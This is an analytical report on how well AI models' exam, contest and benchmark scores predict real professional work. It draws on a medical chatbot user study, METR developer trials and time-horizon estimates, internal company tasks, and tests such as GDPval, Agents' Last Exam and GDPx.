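People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups of users, participants named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so it named one at most about 48% of the time.

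Information got lost in both directions between users and models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average, but they mentioned one in only 69% of conversations with users. One reason is that users left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those.

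The larger loss came after the models had answered, when users named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In users' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, so users chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

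The fall from 95% to under 35% probably overstates what users lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as correct, and users named only 1.3 conditions on average. Accuracy in choosing an action, which doesn't have this problem, fell from 56% to at most 44%.

The models' own results also show a gap between knowledge and decisions. All three models were far better at naming a condition than at choosing what to do about it. Llama 3 ranked first of the three at naming conditions and last at choosing what to do, but with only ten cases, that difference in rank could be luck.

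Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark, but their scores on the questions about a condition hardly correlated with users' results on the matching case. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The combination of high exam scores and poor user results is convincing evidence of a gap between the two. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because some conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Three models are also far too few to show whether a model with a better exam score helps its users more.

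Replacing the users with a language model that played the patient didn't reproduce the users' results. The simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

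In this study, communication explains much more of the gap than missing medical knowledge does. A chatbot that questions patients the way a doctor does might recover some of the lost information. Since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic.

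Experts can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Legal work

In law, exam scores can be compared only loosely with professional work. The three general chatbots in Descrybe's test got at least 88.5% of bar questions right, but tests of legal work have used other models and different marking.

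APEX-Agents is one of the closest tests to a junior lawyer's work. Of its 480 tasks, 160 are in law, and the rest are in investment banking and management consulting. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), the model gets a request and a folder of files and has to produce a finished document, such as a legal memo, which a strict grader then passes or fails against a private list of criteria.

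*ShellBench* (2026), which surveys tests of professional work, notes that APEX-Agents also reports how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, which is much harder than succeeding once.

On Agents' Last Exam, a University of California, Berkeley test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned about 50% to 55% of the marks in business and law. Subtracting this from the bar exam score of 88.5% would not measure how much worse a model does in legal practice, because Agents' Last Exam has different tasks, gives partial credit and combines law and business in one score.

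A better experiment would test the same models on one case in several forms. These could be a bar question that states all the facts, an essay question with the same facts, a folder of contracts and emails with the facts scattered through it, and a client the model has to interview to get them. If scores fell mainly between the essay and the folder, the models' difficulty would be finding the relevant facts. A drop between the folder and the client would suggest that they have trouble interviewing.

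### Contest ability and developers' time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to measure whether AI saves time for experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Both they and outside experts had greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Around the same time, OpenAI's o3 had a simulated Codeforces rating of 2724, higher than the ratings of nearly all human contestants.

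The two results don't contradict each other, because a Codeforces rating measures how well a model solves fully specified problems alone, while the trial measured how developers worked with a tool on projects they already knew well. The developers had to spend time explaining each task and checking and fixing the result, so the trial can't show how well the models would have done the same tasks alone.

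METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the real savings in the second trial were probably larger than measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, the true saving is 15%. But if the developer submits only those seven, the trial will show no saving. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers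 more selective too.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this. It puts METR's overall result at a saving of about 6%, or about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions were chosen to favour large savings, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and isn't a best estimate.

The first trial may have had a milder form of this bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

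### Time horizons

METR also tests models working alone. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In a simple version of the calculation, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 50%.

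*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. These results are good evidence that models can do much longer work than any exam or contest contains.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of tasks that involve three or four days of work, so a user can't hand one over and expect to get it back finished. If β were 1, for example, a user who wanted an 80% chance of success would have to limit tasks to about seven hours.

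The exact number of hours is also uncertain. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model completed nearly all the tasks METR had at the time, and METR has since added harder ones.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if these times were consistently off by as much as people normally differ from each other, the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

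However, the same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

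Models did worse on METR's new tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exam with an answer key can't measure this kind of judgement, because the key fixes in advance what counts as a good answer.

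### Tasks from inside companies

Public tests leave out much of what makes a company's own work difficult, such as unwritten rules, old decisions and colleagues who want different things. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch is one small research organisation, though, and isn't typical of all employers.

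*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by public tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the public-test horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Both ratios are uncertain because Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models and estimated their horizons from their Capabilities Index scores. Staff may also give models the tasks that staff find hardest. Still, an estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove the gap.

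A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so internal horizons would close it in about 18 months if they also doubled every 3.6 months. According to Naam, though, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026.

### Large completed projects

Some finished work shows more ability than an exam score could. One example is Claude Fable 5.2's machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust a grader's opinion. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

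Scores on a saturated exam wouldn't distinguish a model that can complete a professional project from one that can't. But a finished project shows only that the system succeeded at least once, with whatever help it had. Developers seldom publish their failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from their announcements.

Sustained use gives a better idea of that rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

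This is a strong sign that models are useful in real research, but outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling also consists partly of a rise in Epoch's index, which is built from test scores, so it isn't wholly independent evidence that those scores predict performance in professional work.

### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

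OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of two large tests meant to cover professional work in general. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare the model's document, spreadsheet or design with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

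In 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. Scores rose when the researchers gave the models more context, more reasoning effort or better supporting software, so part of the remaining gap came from the test conditions.

GDPval is harder to use for tracking the newest models. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

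*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) covers 55 fields of work done mainly on computers. The researchers asked over 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. They keep about 90% of the exam's 1,490 tasks private to limit contamination.

The model works on a virtual computer with the files and software for the task. Programs then check most of the results against the expert's. Many tasks give no marks unless the work meets a certain condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the finished part would be.

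The best setup at launch was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, which fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Fully completed | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Middle | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The average marks are much higher than the completion rates because many results were partly right. A professional who can check and finish the work might find these partly right results useful, but someone who wants to use the work as it is would not.

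These scores are already out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a new record on Agents' Last Exam. On OSWorld 2.0, another test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%, and Astra took about half as long per task.

GDPval and Agents' Last Exam seem to give different pictures of how close models are to professionals because they measure different things. A model's flawed document can win a comparison on GDPval if the professional's is worse, whereas one failed check on Agents' Last Exam prevents a full pass.

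The details published for Agents' Last Exam also make it possible to separate several explanations for the failures.

| Possible cause | Evidence | How much it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Experts checked that each task included enough information | Probably little |
| Trouble with users | The model works alone from a written description | None |
| Running out of time | 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit | Little |
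| Tools | 34% of public tasks centre on graphical software, but the models mostly wrote scripts instead | Possibly a lot |
| Weak elicitation | GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of tasks in Codex and 20.5% in another program, OpenClaw | A lot for some models |
| Luck between runs | Average marks usually varied by one to three points | Little of the average |
| Poor understanding or a wrong approach | About three quarters of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tool Claude Code | Probably most for that model |

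Although timeouts are rare, a long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. Stable averages also don't show whether a model would complete the same task twice.

Sun and colleagues blame the failures mainly on a lack of specialised knowledge, even though leading models do very well on exams in many of the same fields. MMLU's range of subjects isn't the problem, since by the researchers' count it covers 26 of the 55 fields, while GDPval covers only 16. The models seem to lack knowledge of how people do the work, such as which programs an engineer would use and in what order, and exams rarely test this.

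They also found that the choice of model usually mattered about three times as much as the choice of software around it. One exception was GPT-5.4, whose score nearly tripled with different software, so a firm that tried it only in Codex would have badly underestimated it.

A newer test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, and consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. The best model scored 12% when the test appeared in early November. With either way of choosing tasks, the average score doesn't estimate how much of the economy AI can automate, because it depends on how hard the chosen tasks are.

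### What test scores did predict

The three models in the medical study mostly passed the exam questions, and they named a relevant condition in at least 90% of written cases when they had all the facts. Their high exam scores correctly reflected the knowledge needed to solve those cases, but did not predict the results when a patient had to supply the facts and act on the answer.

Combined scores from many tests also roughly indicate which models will do well at varied work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks second on Artificial Analysis's general index, took first place on GDPx later in November. The index includes some practical tasks, so exam scores alone might predict performance at work less well.

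A general score can mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index but no higher on Artificial Analysis's index for programming agents. The GDPx team also found it weak at software engineering. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the general index but three points lower on the programming index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

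Exam scores and contest ratings probably predict professional performance best when a program can check the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on checkable tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, and exams and contests have correct answers too. A rise in contest ratings is therefore a better reason to expect progress on software with thorough tests than on legal advice or choosing a research project, where nobody may know for months whether the answer was good.
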